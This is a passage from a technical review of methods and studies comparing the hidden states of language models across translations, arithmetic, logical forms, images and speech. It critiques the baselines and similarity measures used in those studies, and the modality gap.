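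The same reasoning supports the Aristotelian hypothesis. Spelling and final punctuation cannot easily explain why neighbours in an image model overlap with those in a language model, since the image model never receives the caption.

### Measures with a direction

All five measures give the same score whichever set of states comes first, except that the Procrustes score depends on which set's size it is divided by. But one set can determine more about another than the reverse. For example, if $y = x^2$, then $x$ determines $y$, but $y = 9$ leaves both 3 and −3 possible for $x$.

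Information imbalance measures this asymmetry with neighbours. For each input $i$, it finds the nearest neighbour $j^*(i)$ in $X$ and checks where that neighbour ranks in $Y$, with rank 1 for the nearest:

$$\Delta(X\to Y) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{rank}_Y\big(i,\ j^*(i)\big).$$

A value near 0 means that neighbours in $X$ are also close in $Y$. If $X$ carries no information about $Y$, the average rank is about $n/2$, so the value is about 1. In the example of $y = x^2$, inputs with nearly equal $x$ also have nearly equal $y$, but inputs with equal $y$ can have very different $x$, as 3 and −3 do.

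Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text*, applied information imbalance to translated book passages in DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They averaged the states of 20 tokens per passage and left out the last two tokens, which were usually punctuation. Imbalance was lowest in the middle layers, where English and Italian states predicted each other equally well. In the last quarter of the network, English states predicted Italian states better than the reverse. Shuffling the translations raised the imbalance to 1 at every layer, so the low values depend on the correct pairing.

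The hidden states of two languages can predict each other equally well even if they lie in different places, because the measure finds neighbours within each language separately. For example, the rotated German states at the start of this section and the English states would predict each other perfectly.

The cause of an asymmetry is also hard to identify. For images and captions, Acevedo and colleagues found an imbalance of about 0.10 from DeepSeek-V3's text states to the states of the image model DINOv2, and about 0.30 in the other direction. The captions might be more informative than the images, since each text combined five people's descriptions, but the asymmetry might also arise because DeepSeek-V3 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as DINOv2. Differences between models can produce an asymmetry even when the input is identical. When DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Llama3-8B read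 the same English text, DeepSeek-V3's states were much more predictive in the second half of the network.

### Which measure answers which question

Cosine similarity with a baseline, or retrieval, is the right choice for testing whether a sentence and its translation occupy the same place in one model. CKA and RSA test whether two sets of hidden states have the same overall shape, even if the sets come from models of different widths. CKA needs a shuffled baseline at every layer. Procrustes is more useful for converting states from one set into the other, provided the researcher tests the rotation on sentences not used to fit it.

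CCA can show whether two sets of hidden states contain the same information up to a linear map, but only with many more inputs than coordinates. Mutual nearest neighbours measures whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both sets. It is the safest of these measures for comparing models of different sizes because unrelated sets score low by chance. Information imbalance shows which set predicts the other better.

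The semantic hub hypothesis holds that inputs with the same meaning have nearby states in a single space. A high CKA between English and German states cannot establish this, because CKA compares the pattern of similarities within each set of states, not where the two sets lie. The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses concern how states are arranged relative to others in the same set, so a low cosine between an image's state and its caption's would not count against either.

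## How close are the hidden states of translations?

In the main experiments, the hidden states of translations are more similar on average than those of unrelated sentences, and the gap is usually widest in the middle layers. How much of that gap comes from meaning depends on what else the translations share, such as names, length or topic.

### English and Chinese sentences

Wu and colleagues tested the semantic hub hypothesis on 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English text and Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, while BLOOM's training data has no dominant language. At each layer, they computed the cosine between the last-token states of each translated pair, then subtracted a baseline, the average cosine for mismatched pairs at that layer. The raw cosines were high.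 Translated pairs exceeded the baseline most clearly in the middle layers, including in BLOOM, so the effect does not require one language to dominate training. The results are plotted as curves without numerical values, so they show how the gap changes across layers better than they show its size.

Wu and colleagues added the words "This represents" after each English sentence, and the Chinese equivalent after each Chinese sentence, because the models tend to switch back to their dominant language after a complete sentence, which would affect the last state. Other templates gave similar results. The template also ensures that every state within a language comes from the same final word, so matched pairs can't score higher just because both sentences end in, say, a question mark. Mismatched pairs use the same two templates, so the baseline includes whatever similarity the templates create.

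The baseline does not control for topic, names or length, and a randomly chosen Chinese sentence usually differs from the correct translation in all three. A model that represented only the general topic of each sentence would produce a gap, and so would one that only carried names and figures through its layers. English and Chinese share fewer tokens than English and French, but they often share numerals and abbreviations. Drawing the mismatched sentences from the same article and matching them for length would make the test harder.

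### Questions about facts

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) controlled for topic more tightly. They built a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 kinds of relation, such as a country's capital or a person's religion. Every prompt has the form "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". They ran LLaMA2-7B on 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M on seven, and compared the hidden states at the last token. The average cosine similarity between English prompts and their translations peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers of both models, even for Arabic, and fell in the last layers.

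To find out what produced this similarity, they also compared prompts about different facts:

| English prompt | Prompt in the other language | Similarity in LLaMA2-7B | Similarity in BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Canada | Capital of Canada | Stays high until layer 28 | Stays high until layer 19 |
| Capital of Canada | Capital of Spain | Starts to fall at layer 12 | Starts to fall at layer 15 |
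| Capital of Canada | Official language of Spain | Falls around layer 9 | Falls around layer 9 |

Between about layers 9 and 12 of LLaMA2, a question about Canada's capital was nearly as close to a foreign-language question about Spain's capital as to its own translation. Similarity at these layers hardly depends on which country the question is about, only on the kind of question. Wang and colleagues infer that the models first identify the relation, then retrieve the answer in a shared space, and finally convert it to the language of the prompt. Logit lens results support this order, because the correct answer starts to rise in the models' rankings at layers 12 and 15, where the similarity between different facts of the same relation starts to fall.

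Two prompts about the same relation share a template and a topic and have nearly the same length, so these factors can't explain why translations are closer than other facts of the same relation in the later middle layers. Shared names might, because a translated prompt mentions the same country or person, and many languages spell "Canada" almost identically. The comparison also changes the subject and the answer together, so it can't show which of the two matters. Testing facts that share an answer but not a subject, such as the locations of two countries on the same continent, would separate them. If the answer mattered most, the similarity would show only that the models prepare the same answer in both languages, not that they represent the whole question alike.

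The tokeniser affects the early part of these curves. LLaMA2 usually treats the final colon as a separate token, so most prompts end with the same embedding in both languages and their similarity starts high. Japanese and Chinese prompts start out less similar to English ones because they use a different colon character. BLOOM often merges the colon with the preceding word, which gives the two prompts different final tokens and lowers their early similarity. How steeply the similarity rises from the early to the middle layers therefore depends partly on punctuation. The gaps between the three comparisons are more reliable because all three involve the same final tokens.

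### Short sentences in four other languages

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* compares English with Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean in LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse-8B. It uses 1,000 sentences per language from Tatoeba, a collection of short example sentences. The gap between matched and mismatched pairs is widest in the middle layers for every language and model.

This experiment takes the state of each sentence's final token, which is usually a punctuation mark. The translation of a question is normally another question, so matched pairs are more likely than random pairs to end in the same kind of mark. That could widen the gap in similarity between matched and random pairs even if their states share no meaning beyond "this is a question". Random pairs also differ in topic, names and length, as in the English and Chinese test.

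Another result in the paper raises doubts about the mismatched pairs. A logistic regression classifier took the two hidden states of each pair, side by side, as input and predicted whether the sentences were translations of each other. Its accuracy was above roughly 70% at most layers. But logistic regression scores each state separately and adds the scores, so it can't check whether two sentences correspond. If the two groups had contained the same sentences in different pairings, their average inputs would have been identical, and accuracy should have been no better than chance. The higher accuracy suggests that the mismatched group contained a different kind of sentence, perhaps longer or on other subjects. If the cosine comparison used the same pairs, part of the gap in cosine similarity could have the same cause.

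### Training with and without translations

Models might place translations close together because their training data contains sentences next to their translations. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* tests this by training four models from scratch, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of text that was 80% English and 20% Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data, depending on the model. To keep the type of text constant, 5% of every model's data came from the same collection of translations, even when the two versions of a sentence were not shown together.

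The cosine test averaged hidden states over the tokens of each sentence in a set of 2,000 translated news sentences, and also compared each Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones. The scores for translations and random pairs rose and fell together, and even an untrained model gave translations higher scores than random pairs. The cosines therefore could not show how much of the similarity came from training.

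PWCCA, a variant of canonical correlation analysis, gave a clearer result. On 20,000 translated pairs, it peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, well above both the untrained model and shuffled pairs. The shuffled comparison is essential because even unrelated vectors with 2,048 coordinates would have an average correlation of about 0.3 in a sample of this size. The comparison with the untrained model helps to rule out shared names as the whole explanation, since names produce shared tokens in an untrained model too. Topic remains uncontrolled, because shuffled pairs differ in topic as well as in exact meaning.

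PWCCA and cosine also give different results for the last layers. After layer 22, the cosines drop sharply but PWCCA falls only slightly. English and Finnish states must still correspond closely at these layers, even though they no longer point in similar directions. A late drop in cosine is therefore not evidence that a model has lost the shared content.

The amount of parallel data had no consistent effect on PWCCA in the finished models. It also barely changed the number of language-neutral neurons, those whose activity barely predicts whether the input is English or Finnish, which was about 51,000 of 132,096 in each model. Strongly language-specific neurons were somewhat rarer in the three models trained with parallel data, which had 398 to 437 neurons that identified Finnish with an average precision of at least 0.9, compared with 496 in the model trained without it. But the number did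 not fall steadily as the share of parallel data grew, and with one training run per setting, some of the difference could be chance.

Parallel data may also have sped up learning. The experimenters pushed each model to continue English stories in Finnish, then compared how coherent these continuations were with its ordinary continuations of the same stories in Finnish. The model with 5% parallel data lost the least coherence during roughly the first fifth of training. By the end of training, it lost 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 4, about as much as the model without parallel data, which lost 0.58.

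So models can learn to represent translations similarly without seeing them side by side. But the web text may contain translated passages that the filters missed, so the experiment doesn't show that models can learn this without any translations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) removes more of this doubt by comparing models that each learned from a single language. CKA was 0.39 to 0.58 higher for matched sentences than for shuffled ones when English was paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic. The difference was about the same for languages with far more text.

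CKA and PWCCA can't show whether two languages occupy nearby positions in one model, so cosine tests on translations remain useful.

### Crossing language with content

Most of the tests above check whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to other sentences in the translation's language. A stronger test also compares the sentence with others in its own language. If the sentence is closer to its translation than to those, content affects the hidden state more than language does.

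To see why, suppose every state has length 1 and is the sum of four perpendicular parts: a vector shared by all inputs, one for the language, one for the content and a remainder unique to the sentence. Let their squared lengths be $m$, $l$, $c$ and $r$, which add up to 1. If the vectors for different languages are perpendicular to each other, and likewise those for different contents, the expected cosines are

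$$T = m + c, \qquad L = m + l, \qquad U = m.$$

Here $T$ is the cosine between translations, $L$ is the cosine between sentences in the same language with different content, and $U$ is the cosine between sentences that differ in both. The effect of content is $c = T - U$ and the effect of language is $l = L - U$. A large shared vector may shrink the difference between these effects, $c - l = T - L$, but cannot reverse its sign.

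Ng (2026), in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, a blog post, applied this design to eight sentences in eight languages. The sentences cover science, poetry, history, cooking, law, medicine, sports and economics, and the languages are English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi. In the first version of the post, from March 2026, Ng tested four large open models: Qwen3.5-27B, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B. The 64 sentences form 2,016 pairs, and for Qwen3.5-27B the post gives these averages "after centering":

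| Pair | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Different languages, same content | 224 | 0.902 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 |
| Different languages, different content | 1,568 | 0.829 |

These averages are too high for states centred on their own mean. If 64 states have similar lengths after centring, their average pairwise cosine must be about −1/63, or −0.016. The averages in the table, weighted by the number of pairs, come to 0.844. Centred states could produce such a figure only if their lengths were extremely unequal, for example if one were as long as the other 63 combined and pointed the opposite way. Elsewhere in the post, a comparison of English, Python and LaTeX has cosines from below −0.2 to above 0.6, as centred states should.

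Ng may have taken the three averages from the raw states by mistake, or may have subtracted a different mean, such as one computed from other text. The post doesn't show whether either explanation is right, which layers the averages cover, or how Ng turned the states of a sentence's tokens into one vector.

If the averages are raw cosines, the shared vector accounts for 0.829 of each state's squared length in the simple model above, content for 0.073, language for 0.062 and the remainder for 0.036. Content would have only slightly more effect than language. This is hard to reconcile with Ng's statement that language identity has "almost vanished" in the middle layers, unless the averages include early and late layers, where language has more influence.

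The gap between 0.902 and 0.891 is small, and the post gives no measure of uncertainty for it. The 224 pairs in each group come from the same eight topics and eight languages, so removing a single topic or language might reverse the order. The layer profiles are better evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, translations are closer to each other than same-language sentences are from about layer 10 to layer 45, and the other three models have a similar pattern. But all four models received the same 64 sentences, so their agreement does not show that the result would hold for other sentences.

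Ng's sentences contain almost no names, and most of the language pairs have different scripts, so shared tokens are unlikely to explain the result. Topic could explain it, because each topic has only one sentence and the topics are as far apart as photosynthesis and soup. If the hidden states encoded only that a sentence was about cooking, all eight versions of the soup sentence would still be close together. Including two different recipes in every language would test whether the states distinguish between sentences on the same topic, as Wang and colleagues' comparison of facts does.

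### Which languages are closest to English

The similarity between translations varies with the language and the model. *LinguaMap* reports that in Qwen-3-32B, the middle-layer cosine with English is nearly 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. In BLOOM-7.1B, the middle-layer cosines are between 0.97 and 0.99, with no comparable drop for Hindi.

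These are raw cosines between averages over whole prompts, with no baseline from sentences that aren't translations of each other, so they can't establish how well each language's meanings match those of English. Tokenisation could produce part of the ranking, because tokenisers often split Hindi into more pieces than French, and the first token's massive hidden state has less weight in an average over more tokens. The Hindi average could therefore point in a different direction from the English one even if the model represented the two sentences the same way.

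Low raw cosines are easier to interpret than high ones, because a large vector shared by all inputs would keep every cosine high. In the last layers of BLOOM-7.1B, the cosine between translations falls to 0.36 for English and Arabic and 0.42 for English and Hindi, so the hidden states in each pair do point in different directions.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) suggests that how close a language's hidden states are to English depends more on the amount of training data than on script. It compares each language's hidden states with the English ones for the same problems. Chinese and Russian, which have plenty of training data, are consistently close to English despite using different scripts. Japanese, Telugu and Swahili are less close, even though Swahili uses the Latin alphabet. Swahili's hidden states are relatively closer to those of other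 languages than to the English ones.

When a model solves a problem correctly in two languages, the hidden states may be similar because they lead to the same answer, as the paper acknowledges. Models usually solve more problems in languages with more training data, so this effect could make those languages look closer to English. It can't fully explain the result for Swahili, whose hidden states were less similar to the English ones both on problems the model solved and on problems it got wrong.

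The similarity of translations may also depend on how closely the language is related to English. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* plots hidden states along their two directions of greatest variation. In these plots, Dutch and Italian are close to English even in the first and last layers, while Japanese and Korean don't fully merge with English even in the middle layers. Script, vocabulary, grammar and training data all differ between these two groups, so four languages aren't enough to identify the cause.

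Models trained only on Swahili or only on Amharic arranged sentences much as the English model did, and the similarity grew as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. So when a multilingual model places a low-resource language such as Swahili far from English, a shortage of training data is a more plausible cause than the language arranging meanings too differently to line up with English.

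### Language identity in the middle layers

*Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) summarises the common view that models do much of their computation in a space shared between languages in the middle layers, and retain some language-specific structure near the input and output. The similarity results are compatible with this view, but the middle layers can still contain information about language. Martins and Dunn found the language clusters described earlier at all layers of Llama 3.2 1B, in two collections of text. They argue that every layer expresses language to some degree, but some more strongly than others.

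Classifiers trained on hidden states support this. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear classifiers to identify the input's language from the first, middle and last layers of a Qwen-2.5 model. The scores ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100. The middle layer scored lowest in each of three sets of results, but never by more than nine points. A classifier can score highly even when the information it uses makes up only a small part of the state, as the earlier example of two languages' averages showed.

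Language can seem to disappear from a plot of hidden states while remaining easy to identify from the states themselves. In the middle layers of the English and Finnish models, the two languages overlap heavily on the two directions of greatest variation. Ng's plots of the same kind show eight clusters by language in the early layers and eight by topic in the middle layers. But two directions are a small part of the space, and the language may be clear in others. Even in the most language-neutral layers of the English and Finnish models, 14 and 15 of 24, only about 60% of neurons were language-neutral. The activity of the rest still gave at least a slight indication of the language.

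*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports that the cosine similarity between different languages' average hidden states rises in the middle layers. A growing vector shared by all the averages could produce this rise even if the Euclidean distance between them stayed the same.

A classifier that seems to detect language may instead detect something that varies with language. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) notes that script, tokenisation and subject matter can all separate languages in a model's hidden states. Script and subject matter can't explain Martins and Dunn's result, because their three languages share an alphabet and the sentences are translations of one another. Tokenisation might contribute, since the tokens differ between Portuguese, Spanish and French.

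The paper also points out that different methods can assign different languages to the same state. One method finds the language whose typical states are most similar to it, while another checks the language of the words that the output step would favour. A Chinese sentence could therefore have a middle-layer state that lies among other Chinese states but favours English words. Both results could be correct, because the first method concerns the language of the input and the second concerns the words that the state would produce.

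## How close are the hidden states of text and of images, sound, code or arithmetic?

Unlike translations, pictures and sounds do not enter a language model as text, and their hidden states start out far from those of any sentence. In most published tests, matched pairs are still closer than mismatched ones, but in some models pictures and text stay in separate parts of the space at every layer.

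### How pictures and sounds enter a language model

Most models that accept pictures rely on a separate network, the encoder, which cuts a picture into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each. These vectors don't fit the language model, so a small network called a connector converts them. In the models that Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, trained, the connector turns a patch vector $z$ into

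$$v = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, z),$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned matrices and $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The resulting vectors usually join the embeddings of the text tokens in one sequence. Each patch then has a hidden state at every layer, just as a word does. PaliGemma, the model in *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026), turns a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 such tokens.

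Sound enters the model in much the same way. The speech models in *Understanding the Modality Gap* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) use the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser, to compute a vector for each short frame of audio. The connector then shortens the sequence of vectors to a fifth of its length.

A few models, such as Chameleon and Emu3, do not use a connector. Their vocabulary includes image codes as well as text tokens. An image tokeniser converts each picture into a sequence of these codes, and the model learns from scratch to predict both kinds of token.

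### One score from hundreds of patches

A caption might have 20 tokens and its picture 1,024, and no image patch corresponds to a word like "with", so researchers have to decide how to reduce the hidden states of all these tokens to one score. Wu and colleagues use the state at the last position of each input. For a picture, this position may be the bottom right corner, though its state can still carry information about the whole picture.

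Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, compare several alternatives. Let $p_i$ be the states of the patches and $t_j$ those of the caption's tokens. Two of the scores are the cosine between the averages and the cosine of the best-matching pair of tokens:

$$\text{SimAvg} = \cos(\bar p, \bar t), \qquad \text{MaxSim} = \max_{i,j}\, \cos(p_i, t_j).$$

Taking the maximum raises the score even when the picture and caption are unrelated. With 1,024 patches and 20 caption tokens, there are 20,480 pairs. If the states were random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the average cosine would be 0 and the highest would be about four standard deviations above it, or 0.06. Real hidden states vary mainly in far fewer directions. If they varied equally in only 50 directions, the highest cosine would be about 0.5. The maximum also grows with the number of tokens, so longer captions tend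 to score higher.

Averaging can also raise the score, as it does for text. If every state has length 1, the average cosine between pairs of tokens is 0.05, and each of the two averages has length 0.5, then SimAvg is 0.05/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.20.

The choice of similarity measure affects the conclusions. In the models that Shukor and Cord trained on a single task each, the similarity between images and text rose with depth when measured by SimAvg or MaxSim, but not by the average over all pairs or the minimum. They conclude that only some image patches become aligned with text.

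### Numerals and number words

Arithmetic avoids this problem, because both inputs are short pieces of text. Wu and colleagues took 1,123 sums and products such as "5+3", wrote each in English words as well, and compared every numeral version with every English version. They sorted the pairs into three groups:

| Group | Example | Number of pairs given |
|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | "5+3" and "five plus three" | 1,123 |
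| Same value, different numbers | "5+3" and "two plus six" | 13,293 |
| Different value | "5+3" and "two plus seven" | 1,247,836 |

Exact translations had the highest similarity, which Wu and colleagues consider unsurprising because the embedding of a numeral is already close to that of its English name. Their similarity exceeded the baseline most in the early and middle layers, and by almost nothing in the final layers. Pairs of expressions with the same value were also more similar than pairs with different values, even when the expressions contained different numbers. This would suggest that the model represents the result of the calculation.

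The counts give some reason to doubt this. There are 1,123 × 1,123 = 1,261,129 pairs, and the last two groups alone add up to that number, so the 13,293 pairs with the same value must include the 1,123 exact translations. If the group's average also includes them, they raise it. For example, if exact translations scored 0.30 above pairs with different values, and the other pairs with the same value averaged the same as pairs with different values, the group's average would still be 0.025 higher.

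Another problem is that sums with the same value also contain similar numbers. The second number in every expression is between 1 and 9, so the first numbers of two sums with the same value differ by at most 8, compared with about 30 on average for randomly chosen sums. "43+5" may therefore be close to "forty-two plus six" because 43 is close to 42, whether or not the model has computed that both equal 48. A better comparison would be with "forty-two plus seven", which has numbers about as similar but a different value.

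### Sentences and their logical forms

Wu and colleagues used a much stricter control for logical forms, a notation that shows who did what to whom. The logical form of "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" lists a selling event with Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the thing sold. The sentences and their logical forms come from COGS, a collection of artificially generated English sentences.

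Sentences were closer to their own logical forms than to those of other sentences. But a random logical form mentions different people and objects, so a model that only matched words would pass this test. Wu and colleagues therefore selected 2,233 sentences with two names and swapped the names in the logical form, for example making Evelyn the seller and Eleanor the recipient. The correct and incorrect versions contain exactly the same words, so any difference in their similarity to the sentence must come from how the words are arranged.

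The correct version was still closer. Word order alone could explain this, since Eleanor comes before Evelyn in both the sentence and the correct logical form. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues also shuffled the parts of the logical form, and the trend remained. This is better evidence of shared meaning than any of their tests with random baselines, because it shows that the states reflect the roles of the two people and not just their presence.

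Unlike the other models, BLOOM did little better than chance once the names were swapped, although it had passed the test with English and Chinese sentences. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not represent inputs this way. BLOOM may also have had trouble with the notation, which is much rarer in training data than Chinese. Either way, its results show that a model can pass a test with random baselines and fail one that depends on who did what to whom. Applying the name swap to translations would show whether, in the other models, the similarity between languages goes beyond shared words and topics.

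Wu and colleagues report no cosine curve for code. They mention only in a footnote that they looked at Python functions paired with English descriptions, and found the correspondence often too abstract and inexact to show up as similar states. This limits the hypothesis, which predicts that inputs with related meanings, such as a function and its description, should have similar states.

### Pictures with captions and sounds with labels

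Wu and colleagues tested pictures using 1,000 photographs with captions and two models, LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B. They tested sound using 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking" and the model SALMONN. In all three models, the hidden states of matched pairs were closer than the baseline.

Neither LLaVA nor Chameleon was trained directly to give pictures and their captions similar vectors. However, LLaVA takes its picture vectors from the encoder of CLIP, which was trained to do this, so part of the correspondence may exist before the vectors reach the language model. Chameleon has no such encoder, so its results are stronger evidence. Both tests use random mismatched pairs, so a shared topic could explain the results, as with translations. The equivalent of the name swap would be a caption with the right objects in the wrong relation, such as a dog chasing a boy for a photograph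 of a boy chasing a dog.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, argue that cosine similarity hardly detects the alignment between sound and text. They compared recordings with descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry" in three newer models, using four kinds of label (animal, emotion, gender and spoken language). For each model and kind of label, they calculated the cosine between every audio label and every text label, and then how much of the variation in these cosines depended on whether the labels matched. Matching accounted for 8.7% of the variation for animal sounds in Qwen2.5-Omni, 9.7% for animal sounds in Audio Flamingo 3, and less than 2% in every other case. Between 88% and 100% of the variation came from labels that were similar to everything.

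Lin and colleagues then listed the 100 or 200 neurons most specific to each label, once for audio and once for text, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Whether the labels matched now explained between 9% and 92% of the variation in overlap. This is good evidence of a correspondence, but the comparison with cosine similarity is unfair because only the neuron method included a form of centring. To find the neurons specific to a label, they subtracted the average activity for the other labels, but they did not do the same before computing the cosines.

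If the labels' general tendency to be similar to everything were removed from the cosine results for animal sounds, at most about 12% of the variation would remain in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, and matching labels would account for at least 70% of that. The cosines also come from activations inside the feed-forward blocks, joined across all layers, rather than from hidden states. The results are therefore a strong argument against raw cosines, but they don't contradict Wu and colleagues, who subtracted a baseline.

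### The modality gap

A matched pair can beat the baseline even if pictures and text are far apart. Researchers call such a separation between kinds of input a modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, described it in CLIP and similar models, which have one encoder for pictures and another for text. Training rewards CLIP when a picture has a higher cosine with its own caption than with the other captions in the same batch. The loss for picture $i$ is

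$$-\log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the vectors of pictures and captions, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a learned constant that ended up at 0.01.

CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, yet the centres of the two groups are 0.82 apart. Liang and colleagues trace this gap to how the encoders start out, before any training. A network with random weights already maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, the same anisotropy that language models have. In one untrained network, pairs of pictures had an average cosine of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, even from the same data.

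Training does little to remove the gap, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Moving all pictures away from all captions doesn't change the loss if every dot product falls by the same amount. Small differences are also enough to favour the correct caption strongly. With $\tau = 0.01$, a matched cosine of 0.3 and a mismatched cosine of 0.2 give the correct caption $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of the wrong one. Liang and colleagues shifted the two groups by varying amounts, recomputed the loss, and concluded that training keeps them apart at a distance that depends on $\tau$.

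### The gap inside language models

A vision-language model processes pictures and text with the same layers, but their input vectors are produced separately, so a gap can exist before the first layer. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, measured the gap before that layer in recent models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. Cosine similarity averaged 0.21 between two tokens of the same kind and 0.02 between a picture token and a text token. A linear classifier told the two kinds apart without error.

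Pictures and text also remain separate inside the network. In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined attention keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a token receives, in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. In the first layer, a measure of the difference between two distributions was 0.57 to 0.95 between picture and text keys, but at most 0.09 between keys of the same kind.

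Shukor and Cord connected encoders for pictures, video and sound to language models with fixed weights, and trained only the connector. The hidden states of text had a high average cosine with each other but a much lower one with those of the other inputs, so text and the other inputs occupied different cones. However, the similarity between a picture and its caption rose with depth. Shukor and Cord call this implicit multimodal alignment, because no part of the training was designed to produce it. They attribute it to the architecture, in which every layer adds a small update to each token's state, and the updates for pictures and text are more alike than the states are.

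That explanation also suggests that the rise could happen without a closer match in meaning. If each layer adds similar vectors to all tokens, the hidden states of every picture and every caption will become more similar, whatever the picture shows. The score covers only pictures paired with their own captions, so we can't use it to tell this effect from a growing match in meaning.

In other models, image and text states do not converge. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) took hidden states from 10,000 pictures and captions and calculated the median cosine between image states and text states at each layer. They also grouped the states into clusters and checked whether each cluster contained only image states or only text states. If every cluster does, the cluster purity below is 1.

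| Model | Median cosine, early layers | Median cosine, late layers | Cluster purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B and 34B | Below 0.10 | Below 0.10 | 1 throughout |
| Emu3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 throughout |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.2 | 0.5 | Falls from almost 1 to about 0.6 |

Three other models, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, behaved like LLaVA. Janus and VILA-U can generate pictures, as Chameleon and Emu3 can, so this ability doesn't explain the separation. A more likely cause is that Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch on pictures and text together, while the other four started from a trained language model. The encoders could also contribute, because Chameleon and Emu3 use image codes that were never matched to captions. But Shukor and Cord found that similarity rose even with encoders that had never been trained on text, so starting from a trained language model is the better explanation.

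The way pictures enter the model also affects whether their hidden states merge with those of text. Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared three designs with the same training data and procedure. One placed picture tokens in the input sequence, and the other two fed picture vectors separately into the attention of each layer. The researchers projected the hidden states of a small model, based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, onto the three directions of greatest variation. With picture tokens in the sequence, picture and text states started in separate cones and merged by the final layers. In the other two designs, they remained apart at every depth.

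The designs explain this. When picture tokens are in the sequence, every layer updates them, which can move them towards text. When pictures enter separately, each layer receives a fresh conversion of the encoder's output, so changes don't build up from layer to layer. As with the plots of languages, though, pictures and text may still differ in other directions. Chameleon also places picture tokens in the sequence, but they don't converge with text, so this placement is not enough by itself.

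### Why matched pairs can be closer without the gap closing

Chameleon-7B appears in both sets of results. Wu and colleagues found that its pictures were closer to their own captions than to others, while Serra and colleagues found pictures and text almost at right angles throughout the network. Both can be true. Suppose two pictures and two captions have these states:

| Input | State |
|---|---|
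| Picture of a dog | (3, 0, 1, 0) |
| Picture of a cat | (3, 0, 0, 1) |
| Caption about a dog | (0, 3, 1, 0) |
| Caption about a cat | (0, 3, 0, 1) |

The first coordinate marks pictures, the second marks text, and the last two represent the animal. Every state has a squared length of 10. The picture of the dog has a cosine of 0.1 with its caption, 0 with the caption about the cat, and 0.9 with the picture of the cat. A matched pair always has a higher cosine than a mismatched pair, so the semantic hub inequality holds and retrieval would be perfect. But each picture is far closer to any other picture than to its own caption.

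Subtracting the baseline hides the gap between pictures and captions, because matched and mismatched pairs both contain one of each. Centring pictures and captions separately would hide it completely, and the picture of the dog and its caption would then have identical states. In Roy and colleagues' terms, the example has weak alignment but not strong alignment.

Chameleon's results therefore support only part of the semantic hub hypothesis. The arrangement of pictures corresponds to that of captions, but the results don't show that the two share a region. Wu and colleagues contrast a shared hub with unconnected regions, and Chameleon seems to fall between them, with separate regions whose contents match. LLaVA is closer to a shared space in its late layers, where some clusters contain both pictures and text.

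The choice of token may also have contributed to the difference between the two studies. In Chameleon, a special token marks the end of each picture. Serra and colleagues found that after the first few layers, more than 40% of this token's nearest neighbours came from pictures of the same kind of animal. The states of ordinary picture tokens gradually lost information about the animal after layer 10. If Wu and colleagues' inputs ended with the special token, their study compared captions with the state that contains the most information about what the picture shows.

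### Speech and its transcript

Speech can be compared with text more closely than pictures can, because a recording and its transcript contain the same words. Xiang and colleagues trained speech models based on four language models from the Llama and Qwen families, then compared the average state of each spoken question with that of its transcript. In all of them, the cosine rose steadily with depth and didn't fall in the late layers, as it typically does for translations. This may be because the models answer both versions in text, so the states don't have to separate again near the output.

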